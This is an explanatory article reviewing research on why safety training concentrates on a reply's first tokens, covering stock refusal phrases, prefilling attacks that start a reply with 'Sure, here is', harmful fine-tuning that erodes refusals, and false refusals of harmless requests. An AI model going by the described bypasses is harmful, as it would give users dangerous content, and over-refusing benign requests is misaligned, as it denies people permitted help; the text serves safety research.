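# Stock refusal phrases in synthetic safety data and the concentration of safety training on a reply's first tokens

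## How models are taught to refuse, and what the argument about stock phrases claims

A large language model is a program that continues text. Companies that offer such models as assistants train them to decline certain requests, such as those for help breaking into a house or making counterfeit money. They do this mostly by pairing harmful requests with replies that decline, and adjusting the model until it replies in the same way. People once wrote those replies by hand, but today language models write many of them, and developers fill in others from templates. Replies produced by models or from templates are synthetic safety data, and many start with the same few words, such as "I'm sorry, but I can't".

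Some safety researchers think that a model trained on thousands of examples with the same opening may learn little more than how to produce that opening. If so, its safety may fail as soon as something changes the first words of its reply. Judging this claim requires knowing how a model produces a reply, how developers train it, and what researchers measure when they study refusals.

### One token at a time

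A model produces its reply in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, given the request and whatever the reply already contains. The software around the model picks a token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on how developers turn raw models into assistants, writes the probability of a whole sequence as the product of these steps. For a request x and a reply with the tokens y₁, y₂, y₃ and so on:

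P(reply | x) = P(y₁ | x) × P(y₂ | x, y₁) × P(y₃ | x, y₁, y₂) × …

The probability of each token after the first depends on the tokens before it, so early tokens influence the rest of the reply. The model can change course later, but it cannot delete what it has already written. People who write "I cannot" seldom go on to do the thing, and a model trained on a lot of ordinary English tends to reproduce that pattern. Opening with "Sure, here is" makes the model more likely to comply.

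### Base models and aligned models

Training starts with pretraining, in which a model learns to predict the next token across a very large amount of text. This produces a base model, which can continue a document but does not reliably answer questions. Lambert prompts the base version of Meta's Llama 3.1 405B with "The president of the united states in 2006 was". It supplies George W. Bush and then continues with fragments of web text about governors, senators and executive orders. Tülu 3 405B, an assistant model from the research institute Ai2, answers the same prompt in two sentences and stops.

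An aligned model is a base model that has been trained further to follow instructions and refuse harmful ones. Some developers release both versions, which lets researchers compare them. Meta released Llama-2-7B and its aligned version, Llama-2-7B-Chat, and Google released Gemma-7B and its aligned version, Gemma-7B-IT.

The further training usually begins with supervised fine-tuning. The model receives a request together with a target reply, and the training procedure raises the probability of each token in that target. In the safety version, which *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026), a paper on excessive refusal, describes, developers mix ordinary requests and their answers with harmful requests and refusals, and train on the whole collection. Training minimises the sum, over all positions in the target, of −ln P(target token | request, earlier target tokens). A target token that the model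 already gives a probability of 0.9 adds about 0.1 to that sum, while one it gives a probability of 0.01 adds about 4.6.

The next stage, preference training, uses pairs of replies to the same request, in which a person or a judge model has marked one as better. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a separate reward model learns from these pairs to score replies, and a reinforcement-learning procedure then adjusts the language model so that its replies earn higher scores. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) applied this to OpenAI's GPT-3 and named the result InstructGPT. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) introduced a shorter method, usually abbreviated to DPO, that needs no reward model. DPO raises the probability of the preferred reply relative to the rejected one, using a frozen copy of the model from before this stage as the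 baseline. According to Lambert, supervised fine-tuning updates the model token by token, whereas RLHF works on the whole response and also shows the model what to avoid.

The two stages can share their data. In *Human or Synthetic?*, Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues (2026) took the targets for supervised fine-tuning from the preferred replies in their preference pairs, then ran DPO on the same pairs. In a pipeline like that, both stages train the model on any phrase that recurs in the preferred replies.

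### Who writes the refusals

Lambert defines synthetic data as any training data output by another AI system. Its main advantage is price. Lambert estimates that in 2026 one piece of human preference data costs a dollar or more, sometimes above ten dollars per prompt, while a model's judgement costs less than a cent. For helpfulness conversations, Banerjee and colleagues estimated about $1.30 for a human example and $0.01 for a synthetic one. Neither estimate is for refusals specifically. Developers can also revise synthetic data more quickly, and Lambert thinks strong models now write better answers than most people can supply at scale. He says synthetic data has largely replaced human data for supervised fine-tuning, but leading companies still highly value human preference data.

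An even simpler method is to use fixed sentences as refusals. The safety dataset in *Characterizing Model-Native Skills* (2026) has two harmless requests for every harmful one, and pairs each harmful request with a one-sentence refusal drawn at random from a list of 20.

*Refuse without Refusal* (Kim and Kim, 2026) divides longer refusals into a sentence that declines and a rationale that explains why. In a refusal pieced together from the paper's examples, a request for ways to make counterfeit money is declined with "Sorry, but I can't help with that request," followed by the rationale, "Counterfeiting money is illegal and can result in serious consequences." The refusal opening is only the first few tokens of the reply, here "Sorry, but I can't". A stock opening is one that recurs nearly word for word across many examples or replies.

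### What researchers measure

To find out where in a reply training has changed a model, researchers compare the aligned model with its base at each position. They take a fixed text as the reply and give both models the request and the first k − 1 tokens of that text. Each model then yields a probability for every possible next token. Per-token divergence is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions, at position k:

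Dₖ = Σ pₖ(v) × ln( pₖ(v) / qₖ(v) )

The sum runs over every token v in the vocabulary, where p is the aligned model's distribution and q is the base model's. Dₖ is zero when the two distributions are identical, and it grows as the aligned model puts more probability on tokens that are unlikely under the base model.

In an example with only two tokens in the vocabulary, "I" and "Sure", the aligned model starts its reply to a harmful request with "I" at probability 0.9 and "Sure" at 0.1, while the base model gives them probabilities of 0.2 and 0.8. Then D₁ = 0.9 × ln(0.9/0.2) + 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.8), or about 1.15. If at some later position the aligned model splits its probability 0.6 to 0.4 between the two tokens and the base model splits it evenly, the divergence there is only 0.02. The measure is asymmetric, so swapping the two models in the first calculation gives 1.36 instead of 1.15.

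The measurement depends on the choice of text as much as on the formula. Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) used harmful answers as the fixed replies in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*. The divergence at position 20 therefore reflects how far training has changed the model's next-token prediction after 19 tokens of a harmful answer, not in the middle of a refusal.

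Prefilling means writing the first tokens of a model's reply and letting the model continue from there. An attacker might begin the reply to a dangerous request with "Sure, here's a detailed guide", and a researcher might begin a base model's reply with "I cannot" to see what follows. Anyone who runs an open model on their own computer can prefill its replies, and according to the 2024 paper, Anthropic's interface for its Claude models offered prefilling at the time as a way to steer replies.

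Such tests need harmful requests and a way to grade the replies. A common choice is HEx-PHI, a benchmark from *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (Qi, Zeng and colleagues, 2023). It contains 330 harmful instructions, 30 in each of 11 categories drawn from the prohibited uses listed in Meta's and OpenAI's policies. A judge model, GPT-4, receives the policy, the instruction, the reply and a rubric, and scores the reply from 1 to 5 for harm. The paper's harmfulness rate is the share of replies that score 5. The attack success rate is the share of requests that receive a harmful reply when they come with an attack, such as a prefilled opening.

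A judge that reads the whole reply is especially useful for studying refusals. *Residual Stream Analysis of Overfitting And Structural Disruptions* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reports that some benchmarks simply search the reply for phrases from a fixed list of refusals. Such a test would count a refusal in unfamiliar words as unsafe, and it could count a harmful answer as safe if the model said "I'm sorry" first.

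Safety training can also cause false refusals, in which a model refuses a harmless request, often because it merely sounds harmful. Liu and colleagues show a small Llama model declining to help a user who asks how to "smash" an exam next week. Kim and Kim use the pair "How do I blow up a house?" and "How do I blow up a balloon?", which share most of their words, though only the first calls for a refusal.

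### The argument in five claims

With these terms in place, the case against stock phrases comes to the following:

1. Safety data, and the refusals that models produce after training, repeat a few openings.
2. Such an opening is enough to produce a refusal, so safety training need change little else.
3. Aligned models do in fact differ from their base models mainly at the opening.
4. Safety therefore fails when something bypasses the opening.
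5. More varied wording in the refusals would make safety sturdier.

Qi and colleagues supplied most of the core argument in 2024, along with the term "shallow safety alignment" for training that mainly changes a model's first few output tokens. Liu and colleagues argue that heavy reuse of standard phrases in training data leads a model to memorise them and encourages shortcut learning, in which a model learns a surface regularity that works on the training examples instead of the rule its developers intended. They are more concerned with false refusals than with attacks. *Characterizing Model-Native Skills* deliberately varies the wording, using 20 templates "to avoid overfitting to any single refusal pattern". *Mood Matters* (2026) makes a related argument about the wording of requests, that too little linguistic variety in post-training data teaches models to refuse requests phrased in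 familiar sentence forms.

A made-up example shows how the second and fourth claims fit together. Suppose a base model opens its replies to harmful requests with a refusal 20% of the time and with agreement 80% of the time. It goes on to produce harmful content after 2% of the refusal openings and 80% of the agreeing ones. Its overall rate of harmful replies is 0.2 × 0.02 + 0.8 × 0.8, or about 64%. If training raises the share of refusal openings to 99% and changes nothing else, the rate drops to 0.99 × 0.02 + 0.01 × 0.8, or just under 3%, and the model would pass an ordinary safety test. But an attacker who prefills the agreeing opening still gets harmful content 80% of the time.

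That a refusal opening would suffice shows only that an easy solution exists, and real training might do more than it has to. Per-token divergence can help settle whether it does, but can't settle it alone. A small average difference late in the reply might be concentrated on the tokens that turn an answer away from harm, so a model could differ from its base mostly at the opening and still recover from a bad start. Ruling this out requires a test that forces the bad start, as prefilling does.

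The recommendation to vary the wording does not follow from the other four claims, even if all of them are true. Those claims concern where in the reply the model settles on refusal, and varied wording changes only the words used there. The 20 templates include "I can't assist with that", "I'm unable to help with this" and "I must decline that request", which all decline within three or four words. Even in "That's something I can't produce or participate in", "can't" is the fourth word. A model could learn to spread its probability evenly over 20 such openings and still decide at the first token whether to refuse. A prefilled "Sure, here is" would bypass all 20. Developers could also vary the position without varying the wording, by placing the same refusal sentence after five tokens of a harmful answer in one example and after fifty in another.

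Besides the diagnosis, the argument for varied wording as a remedy assumes that a model with no single phrase to memorise will learn something better, such as what makes a request harmful. Liu and colleagues' account of memorisation makes this plausible for false refusals, but it gives much less reason to expect a model to stop once its reply has begun with "Sure".

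## How uniform refusal openings are, and where the uniformity comes from

Counting is enough to test the first of the five claims, that safety data and the models trained on it repeat a few openings. Qi and colleagues gave the 330 harmful instructions in HEx-PHI to two models. Llama-2-7B-Chat, from 2023, began 96.1% of its replies (about 317) with "I cannot" or "I apologize". Gemma-7B-1.1-IT, a 2024 update of Google's aligned Gemma model, began 96.7% (about 319) with "I am unable".

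Every HEx-PHI instruction plainly breaks a developer's rules, so a flat refusal is nearly always the right reply. Replies open in more varied ways when the requests are more varied.

### Nine models on the same prompts

Li, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Self and Cross-Model Distillation for LLMs*, sent 510 prompts to nine models and counted the phrases that opened the replies. Many of the prompts asked for help with illegal activities, while others touched on sensitive topics, sought confidential information or did not make sense. GPT-4o judged which replies were refusals. Its verdicts on whether a reply was safe matched human labels 99.6% of the time on a sample of 500. The percentages below are shares of each model's 510 replies.

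| Model | Most frequent opening | Its share | Top three openings together | Refusal rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus | "I apologize" | 58% | 93% | 94.5% |
| Vicuna-13B | "I'm sorry" | 59% | 87% | 87.7% |
| Vicuna-7B | "I'm sorry" | 50% | 83% | 84.7% |
| Llama-3-8B | "I cannot" | 63% | 79% | 85.3% |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | "I cannot" | 60% | 74% | 85.5% |
| Llama-3-70B | "I cannot" | 54% | 73% | 81.2% |
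| GPT-3.5 | "I'm sorry" | 52% | 72% | 93.7% |
| GPT-4 | "I'm sorry" | 51% | 71% | 91.8% |
| GPT-4o | "I'm really sorry" | 26% | 60% | 86.9% |

In eight of the nine models, a single phrase opened at least half of all replies. The exception was GPT-4o, which split its apologies almost evenly between "I'm really sorry" and "I'm sorry". Replies with uniform openings could still be varied and detailed after that. Claude 3 Opus had the most repetitive openings of the nine, yet its outright refusals were on average more than three times as long as GPT-4's.

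The replies are more alike at the first token than phrase counts suggest. Most models treat the "I" in "I'm" as a separate token, so "I apologize" and "I'm sorry" start identically, and at least 91% of Claude's replies began with "I". But "I" also begins "I'm happy to", which opened 14% of Llama-3-70B's replies and was followed by a "However". A shared first token is therefore weak evidence that refusal is already determined by that point, and three or four shared opening tokens are better evidence.

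Li and colleagues think these counts show that uniform refusals can make a model safer, but their table gives this little support. Across the nine models, the correlation between the last two columns is only about 0.2, and without Claude it is slightly negative. Within the GPT family, and between the two Vicuna models, the more uniform model does refuse more often. This is partly because of how uniformity is measured, since a model that refuses more has more replies in which to use a refusal phrase. As a share of refusals instead of all replies, the top three openings account for roughly 97% and 99% in the two Vicuna models, about the same as in Claude, although the Vicuna models refused 10 and 7 percentage points less often than Claude.

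All eleven models in these two studies were released by mid-2024. The counts support the claim for the generation of models that Qi and colleagues wrote about, but they are poor evidence about current assistants, whose developers have had time to change their data and house style.

### Refusing first in the training data

Kim and Kim took their safety examples from Safety-Tuned LLaMAs, a public dataset of requests and safe replies. They searched it for replies that open with a refusal phrase from a fixed list and then go on to explain. Of the dataset's 2,163 replies, 1,922 (89%) matched, as did 222 (87%) of the 256 randomly sampled replies they used for training. The search misses refusals worded differently from those on the list, so the real share could be higher.

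This count measures the position of refusal phrases more than their wording. A reply qualifies if it opens with any phrase on the list, so the 1,922 replies could all share one opening or use dozens. The of count shows that the dataset teaches models to decline first and explain afterwards, but not how often any one phrase recurs, which is what the complaint about stock phrases is about. It also doesn't separate replies by author, so it is no evidence that the uniformity comes from machine-written replies. People would probably put the refusal first too. Qi and colleagues note that it would be unnatural for a human writer to begin a harmful answer and then refuse.

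Kim and Kim made the pattern stricter by having another model, Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, rewrite the sampled replies so that each began with one short refusal, followed by at least two sentences of rationale. This gave them a clean starting point for their experiments. It also shows how a machine rewriting step can remove whatever structural variety a dataset had.

### How synthetic refusals get their openings

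The simplest way to control a refusal's opening is to edit it by rule. Li and colleagues took 50 of a model's own refusals, replaced the opening phrase with one they had chosen or put the new phrase in front, and fine-tuned the model on the edited replies. They repeated this with three phrases. Before the training, Vicuna-7B opened 50% of its replies with "I'm sorry". After training on refusals edited to contain "I'm sorry", it used that phrase in 81% of its replies. The equivalent figures were 90% for "As an AI language model" and 84% for "I apologize".

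This is good evidence that wording in the data causes wording in the replies, since the runs were set up to differ only in the chosen phrase. The training used just 50 examples, though it went through them 50 times. Old openings sometimes remained. When the target was "As an AI language model", Llama-3-8B-Instruct used it in 62% of replies but still began 28% with "I cannot", its most common opening before the training.

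A developer can also copy refusals from a stronger model, usually called the teacher. In a second experiment Li and colleagues fine-tuned the same three models on 50 replies from Claude 3 Opus, picked at random from the prompts that both Claude and the model in training had handled safely. All three took on Claude's phrases, in different proportions:

| Model | "I apologize" | "I'm sorry" |
|---|---|---|
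| Claude 3 Opus (teacher) | 58% | 33% |
| Vicuna-7B after training | 45% | 44% |
| Vicuna-13B after training | 75% | 13% |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct after training | 89% | 4% |

A teacher's common openings therefore spread to every model trained on its refusals. At Claude's rates, a dataset of 10,000 replies would contain about 5,800 that open with "I apologize". Two of the three students used that phrase even more often than their teacher did, possibly because it happened to be overrepresented in the 50 examples drawn, or because of how the replies were generated. Li and colleagues ran the commercial models on their default settings, which normally allow some randomness, but had the Vicuna and smaller Llama models always pick the most probable token. Under that setting, a model will use a phrase almost every time even if it is only slightly more probable than the alternatives.

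Developers can instead ask a model to write refusals to specification. Von Recum, Schnabl and colleagues (2024), for example, did this in *Cannot or Should Not?* to train classifiers that sort refusals by reason. They drew up a tree of reasons with 992 end points. Some branches cover things a model should not do, such as revealing private information, and others cover things it cannot do, such as producing an image when it only handles text. For each end point, they gave a language model the path through the tree and earlier examples, and it wrote new requests that call for that kind of refusal. A similar step produced the refusals.

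The team then had the refusals paraphrased, shortened, lengthened, made more empathetic, or turned into "soft" refusals, which decline gently without an outright no and offer an alternative. Combined with 14 ways of altering the requests, these five rewordings turned more than 100,000 synthetic refusals into over 7 million. The soft refusal is the most likely of the five to change where in the reply the refusal becomes clear, as well as how it is worded.

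### More variety in the data than in the replies

*Refusal geometry reflects refusal training* (Labunets, 2026) describes a model that was trained on varied refusals but did not produce varied refusals in use, so it was not simply copying its data. The model was OLMo-2-0425-1B-Instruct, an assistant from Ai2 with about a billion parameters. The data came from the training portion of WildJailbreak, a collection of harmful prompts and replies to them.

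Labunets measures the variety of openings by stable rank, which describes how many directions a set of vectors effectively spans. Each reply becomes a row in a matrix with one column for every token in the vocabulary. The row has a 1 in the column of the reply's first token and 0 everywhere else. Stable rank is the sum of the squared entries divided by the square of the matrix's largest singular value. With N replies, the sum of squares is simply N. The square of the largest singular value turns out to be the number of replies that start with the commonest token, c_max, so:

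stable rank = N / c_max

If all 80 replies in a set start with "I", the stable rank is 1. If 40 of them do, it is 2, and if the replies are split evenly among 16 first tokens, it is 16. Claude's replies in the earlier count would have a stable rank of at most about 1.1, because at least 462 of the 510 start with "I". The measure depends only on the share of replies that start with the most common token. A set with 40 replies starting with "I" and 40 with "Sorry" therefore scores 2, as does a set with 40 starting with "I" and the other 40 each starting with a different token.

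Labunets put together nine sets of 80 harmful prompts, all of which OLMo refuses, with each set drawing on between 1 and 16 groups of first tokens. As the number of groups grew, the stable rank of the openings in WildJailbreak's replies rose steeply, while that of OLMo's own refusals stayed much lower. OLMo gave similar refusals even to prompts whose refusals in the dataset are varied.

The comparison does not establish that training narrows the variety in the data. Labunets chose the sets to span a range of first tokens, so most refusals in WildJailbreak as a whole might still start with "I". Labunets also does not report that OLMo was trained on these particular replies. If it wasn't, the model may have learned its openings from other, more repetitive data.

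A model could produce a gap like this even if it had learned the dataset's openings perfectly. Suppose 40% of the refusals in a dataset start with "I", twelve other tokens start 5% each, and the request doesn't help predict the first token. The stable rank of the data is 1/0.4, or 2.5. Supervised fine-tuning trains a model to match these frequencies, so a perfectly trained model would give "I" a probability of 40%. Sampling from the model's probabilities would roughly reproduce the variety in the data, but always taking the most probable token would start every refusal with "I" and reduce the stable rank to 1. Later training on preferences could also narrow the openings if the preferred replies tend to share a phrase. To tell these causes apart, a researcher would need to know what the model was trained on and examine its first-token probabilities as well as the token it picks.

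### Whether machine authorship is the cause

The audit by von Recum and colleagues can't show whether machines write more uniform refusals than people do. The team generated one set of refusals and collected another of more than 8,600 from public datasets used for instruction training and RLHF. They call the collected set "human", but the label refers to the annotators who classified the refusals by reason. The team says that the contents of such public datasets are usually written by human annotators or generated by language models. Each record contains the system prompt, the user's messages and the reply, but not who wrote the reply. Comparing the two sets would therefore compare a mix of human and machine writing with machine writing.

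The way they collected the refusals would also bias a count of openings. They started from a few known refusals and converted every example in the datasets into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. They then looked for examples close to the average of the known refusals, had a language model confirm the best candidates, added those to the collection and repeated the search. This method finds typical refusals efficiently but is more likely to miss unusual ones, so the collected refusals could look more uniform than those in the full datasets.

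The experiments on openings do not isolate authorship either, because Li and colleagues compared edited machine refusals with refusals copied from another machine. Some of the fixed phrases in this research are human work. Kim and Kim wrote 15 variants of a refusal by hand to test varied wording, and Labunets manually collected a set of refusals for fine-tuning. If a person writes one sentence and a script pastes it into thousands of examples, those examples are as repetitive as any that a language model produces.

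There are still good reasons to suspect machine-written data. A single teacher can supply an entire dataset, and one model can strongly prefer a particular phrase, as Claude 3 Opus does. A large group of human writers would have more varied habits, unless their employer gave them a script. On this account, the uniformity comes from relying on one source without asking for varied wording, and a developer could avoid it by using several teachers or by requesting different wordings, as von Recum and colleagues did. A direct test would have people and language models refuse the same harmful requests under the same instructions, count the openings in both sets, and then train copies of one base model on each set.

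## Why learning gathers on the first tokens of a refusal

A language model with no safety training will usually decline a harmful request if its reply already begins with the first few words of a refusal. Qi and colleagues tested this on the base models Llama-2-7B and Gemma-7B, using the HEx-PHI requests. They first let each model reply freely, then prefilled its replies with each of five refusal openings. For three of these openings, the table gives the share of replies that GPT-4 judged harmful.

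| Prefilled opening | Llama-2-7B (base) | Gemma-7B (base) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 68.6% | 85.4% |
| "I apologize" | 14.4% | 14.1% |
| "I am unable" | 8.1% | 3.9% |
| "I apologize, but I cannot" | 2.1% | 1.0% |

With no prefilling, the aligned versions of the two models gave harmful replies 0% and 2.1% of the time. On this test, prefilling five words made each base model about as safe as its aligned version. "I apologize" alone reduced harmful replies less, probably because almost anything can follow an apology, including an answer, while "I cannot" makes a refusal much more likely. The scoring slightly favors the base models, since a vague or rambling reply can get less than the top harm score and so count as safe.

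### A shortcut that training does not penalise

These base models can already finish a refusal but rarely start one. Training Llama-2-7B to open 99% of its replies with "I apologize, but I cannot" would by itself cut its rate of harmful replies to about 3%. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) claims more broadly that safety training only makes a model's existing refusal patterns more likely and leaves intact its ability to produce harmful content. The paper infers this from research on reasoning, so the prefilling results are more direct evidence that the refusal patterns existed before safety training.

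A cheap solution matters only if training lets the model keep it. Qi and colleagues describe an extreme case. Let h be a harmful answer to the request x, and h₁ its first token:

P(h | x) = P(h₁ | x) × P(rest of h | x, h₁)

Training could push the first factor to 0 and leave the second at 1. The model would then never produce the harmful answer by itself, but would always complete that answer if something else supplied h₁.

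In ordinary safety data, the reply text before each target token comes from a refusal, because people seldom write examples that start harmfully and then stop. Supervised fine-tuning on this data therefore does little to train the model to stop after an opening such as "Sure, here is".

In RLHF, the reward model scores replies that the model generates. By then, supervised training has usually taught the model to refuse most harmful requests. If only one reply in 1,000 still starts with agreement, a batch of 500 has only about a 39% chance of containing one, so the reward model has almost none to penalize. Qi and colleagues conclude that a model that always opens with a refusal receives hardly any penalty for relying on the shortcut.

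This explanation fits DPO less well, because DPO's training pairs can include a complete harmful answer as the rejected reply, and its loss covers the later tokens of that answer. But *A Common Pitfall of Margin-based Language Model Alignment* (Yuan, Zeng and colleagues, 2024) points out that losses of this type specify only the difference between the preferred and rejected replies, not how the model should treat each one individually. The first token can supply much of that difference.

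DPO can concentrate learning on a reply's first token, but it doesn't always do so. Suppose training raises the probability of the refusal's first token from 0.05 to 0.96 and lowers that of the harmful answer's first token from 0.8 to 0.008. The margin, which DPO measures in logarithms, grows by ln(19.2) + ln(100), or about 7.6, without any change at later positions. DPO scales its updates for each pair by a factor that starts at 0.5 and shrinks as the margin grows, at a rate that depends on a setting called β. With β at 0.5, the factor would now be about 0.02, so training would do little to make the rest of the harmful answer less likely. The factor would still be 0.32 if β were 0.1, and training would continue to adjust probabilities at every position.

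### Small gradients after a predictable opening

*When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (Lyu, Cai and colleagues, 2026) tries to show that training concentrates learning on a refusal's first tokens, rather than merely allowing this outcome. The argument rests on the gradient of the loss, which shows which way to change each of the model's parameters and how strongly the loss responds. Each token in the target reply contributes its own gradient, and a token with a small gradient has little effect on what the model learns.

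The argument starts from an assumption they call autoregressive consistency. Once a reply is under way, the base model predicts the rest of it almost perfectly. More exactly, for every request x and reply y in the safety data, and for any small number ε, there is a position t_c after which

P_base(yₜ₊₁ | x, y₁ … yₜ) > 1 − ε

Lyu and colleagues make this assumption for harmful replies as well as refusals.

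A model gives every token in the vocabulary a score, and a function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities that add up to 1. When one token already has nearly all the probability, small changes in the scores barely change the probabilities. With two tokens, the rate at which a token's probability p changes with its own score is p(1 − p). That rate is 0.25 when p is 0.5, but only about 0.01 when p is 0.99.

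From this Lyu and colleagues derive a proposition about every position after t_c. In words, the model's next-token probabilities there respond only weakly to changes in its parameters. As a formula:

‖∇P(· | x, y₁ … yₜ)‖ < C√(2ε)

The left side is the size of the gradient of those probabilities with respect to the parameters, and C is an upper limit on how strongly the parameters affect the scores. If ε is 0.0001, the right side is about 0.014C.

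They then apply the result to supervised fine-tuning and DPO. In supervised fine-tuning, each late token can add at most C√(2ε)/(1 − ε) to the gradient, so when ε is tiny the update comes mainly from the early tokens. The update barely changes late predictions, so the assumption still holds in a slightly weaker form at the next step, and the argument repeats. After a fixed number of steps, the model has changed mostly at the start of its replies.

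The theorem depends on two conditions. The learning rate must stay below a cap that shrinks as the number of training steps grows, which limits how far the parameters can move in total. Lyu and colleagues also assume that training succeeds at the early positions. The theorem therefore shows that late predictions stay close to the base model's if the parameters move little enough, but it doesn't show that such small changes would be enough to teach refusal.

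### Near-certainty in the theory, about 0.5 in the data

Lyu and colleagues tested their assumption on Llama-2-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, using 256 harmful instructions from Qi and colleagues, each paired with a refusal and a harmful answer. At each position, they recorded the probability that the base model gave to the actual next token. For both refusals and harmful answers, the average rose sharply over the first few tokens and then levelled off at around 0.5, well below the near-certainty they had assumed. They say this supports a "soft" version of the assumption, and argue that 0.5 is already high for open-ended text, where many words could come next.

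That is a fair point about language, but it doesn't fix the proof. When ε is 0.5, the factor √(2ε) equals 1, and every probability distribution satisfies that limit. The bound then can't be used to distinguish late tokens from early ones.

The proof also does not rule out that the late tokens together dominate the gradient, because its bound applies to each token separately and a refusal can have hundreds of late tokens. One refusal that Qi and colleagues quote from Llama-2-7B-Chat is 325 tokens long. Even if the model is 99% certain of each late token, 300 of them could together contribute up to about 43C to the gradient, while five opening tokens could contribute at most about 7C. These are only upper limits, and the contributions of different tokens may partly cancel.

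A different assumption would support the same conclusion without requiring certainty. In supervised fine-tuning, take all the examples that share the same request and the same text so far. Averaged over them, the gradient on a token's score is simply

model's probability for the token − the token's share in the data

If the base model gives "request" a probability of 0.5 after "I cannot fulfill your", and half the refusals in the data continue that way, training's upward and downward pushes on that probability cancel. The model then has nothing to learn there, even though it is far from certain of the next word. The account holds only if the base model's predictions match the refusals once they have begun. An average probability of 0.5 is compatible with such a match but doesn't confirm it.

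Later positions should also change where the training refusals differ from what the base model would write. For example, if a developer's refusals always end by suggesting a helpline, which base models mostly don't do, the gradient at those tokens would be large until the model learned the habit. Some of the late differences between base and aligned models may therefore reflect a developer's house style and have little to do with safety.

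The choice of text probably also raised the measured probabilities. Llama-2-7B-Chat generated the refusals in this dataset, and Llama-2-7B is its base model. If alignment changed the chat model only at the start of its replies, the base model would predict the rest well, which makes the Llama-2 result partly circular. The same rise in Llama-3.1-8B is better evidence. But all the refusals still came from one model, and text that a model generates from its more probable tokens is generally easier to predict than human writing. If that is true of these refusals, machine authorship could contribute to shallow learning through the predictable text after the stock opening as well as through the opening itself.

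### The incomplete-learning account

An earlier explanation attributes this concentration to a token's position rather than its predictability. Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning*, argue that the training signal weakens along the reply, so safety training only partly changes the model's later predictions. They give two reasons. A late token depends on a longer stretch of earlier text, and they think its gradient is diluted as it passes through the computations connecting the two. Early tokens also influence every prediction that follows, so the loss at many later positions feeds back into them, while a late token affects little beyond its own prediction.

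Both accounts predict weak learning late in an ordinary refusal, but they differ on late tokens to which the base model assigns low probability. Such a token produces a large gradient wherever it occurs according to Lyu and colleagues, whereas Bach and colleagues' account implies that its gradient should be weak because it comes late.

The evidence so far favours the explanation that the later tokens of a refusal produce little learning because they are predictable, rather than because they come late. Base models learn during pretraining from tokens thousands of positions into a document, so a late position alone can't prevent learning. Qi and colleagues also changed a model's later predictions substantially with only 256 recovery examples, in which a refusal starts after as many as 100 tokens of a harmful answer. "I cannot" is a very surprising continuation at that point, and the model learned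 it readily.

Bach and colleagues' formula for gradient size also covers only part of their explanation. It uses the gradient of the loss at one position, so it leaves out the feedback from later losses that their second reason depends on. Because these models apply the same parameters at every position, an update from an early token can also change predictions at later positions.

Their evidence comes from the predictions of finished models. They count "base-favored" tokens, which the base model rates as more probable than the aligned model does, and treat them as signs of unfinished training. For harmful requests with openings designed to get past a refusal, they found about 45 such tokens at each of the first three positions and about 35 from the fifteenth position onwards. For harmless requests, the figures were about 30 and 25.

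The count falls along the reply, but it should rise if it measured unfinished training. Bach and colleagues attribute the high early count to a contest between the old and new preferences. A simpler reading is that probabilities sum to 1, so training that raises the probability of some tokens must lower that of others, and the count will be high where training changed the probabilities most. The comparison also used models from different releases, Llama-3.1-8B as the base and Llama-3-8B-Instruct as the aligned model, so some differences may not come from alignment.

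A second experiment better supports the word "incomplete". While Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct was generating a reply, Bach and colleagues lowered the score of each token that the base model preferred more than the aligned model did, in proportion to the difference. This exaggerates whatever difference alignment has made. Prefilling four tokens produced a harmful reply 47.5% of the time without this change and 0.2% of the time with it. Safety training appears to have left a weak effect at later positions, which amplification made strong enough to prevent most of these harmful replies. The result doesn't show why the effect was weak, so it is equally compatible with predictable refusals and with a decaying signal.

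### Surprise and harm as sources of the signal

Qi and colleagues measured gradients directly in a related case, in which further training damages a model's safety. They fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on 100 harmful requests with harmful answers and recorded the loss and the gradient at each token position. Both were much larger at the first few tokens, where the aligned model would usually begin a refusal. Six training steps raised the share of harmful replies from 1.5% to 87.9%.

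Qi and colleagues also found large gradients on the first tokens when they fine-tuned on harmless data. Alignment had made the model very likely to open with phrases such as "Sure, I'd be happy to help!", but the examples in two ordinary datasets went straight to the answer, so the model gave their first tokens a low probability. After ten steps of fine-tuning on Samsum, a dataset of summaries, the model gave harmful replies to 22.1% of the HEx-PHI requests, close to the 25.5% it reached after more than 600 steps. The researchers suspect that the large updates to these friendly openings also disturbed the refusals that start at the same positions.

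In both cases the gradient was large where the loss was large, as an explanation based on surprise would predict. This is imperfect evidence about how models initially become aligned, because it comes from training that weakened their alignment. Meta has not released the data and procedure it used to align Llama 2, so outsiders cannot repeat the measurement on the original run.

Young (2026), in *Why Is RLHF Alignment Shallow?*, derives the concentration from harm without assuming predictable text. For training that scores a whole reply for harm, the paper shows that the gradient at a position is the covariance between the expected harm of the finished reply, given the token chosen there, and the direction in which the parameters must move to make that token more likely. If every possible next token leads to the same expected harm, the covariance is zero and the model learns nothing at that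 position.

Suppose replies starting with "I" are harmful 2% of the time and those starting with "Sure" 80% of the time. The choice of first token then strongly affects the chance of harm, so its gradient is large. After "I cannot help with that", nearly every continuation is harmless, so the gradient vanishes no matter how uncertain the model is about its next word. Young calls the point where the outcome is settled the harm horizon. This point can also come early in a harmful reply. If a model always completes an answer that opens with "Sure, here is", the harm is settled by then, and no training signal remains for stopping halfway.

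This avoids the problem of the 0.5 probabilities, but only for methods such as RLHF. Supervised fine-tuning trains on every target token whether or not the token affects harm, so the argument for concentration there still depends on how well the base model predicts refusals. Both explanations can be true of a model that goes through both stages.

### What more varied openings would change

None of these explanations requires refusals to open alike. To use invented numbers, suppose a base model starts 5% of its replies to harmful requests with a refusal, and 96% of the replies in the safety data start with one. In one case, every refusal, whether in the data or from the base model, opens with the same token. In another, the refusals from each source are split equally among the same sixteen first tokens.

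| | One opening | Sixteen openings |
|---|---|---|
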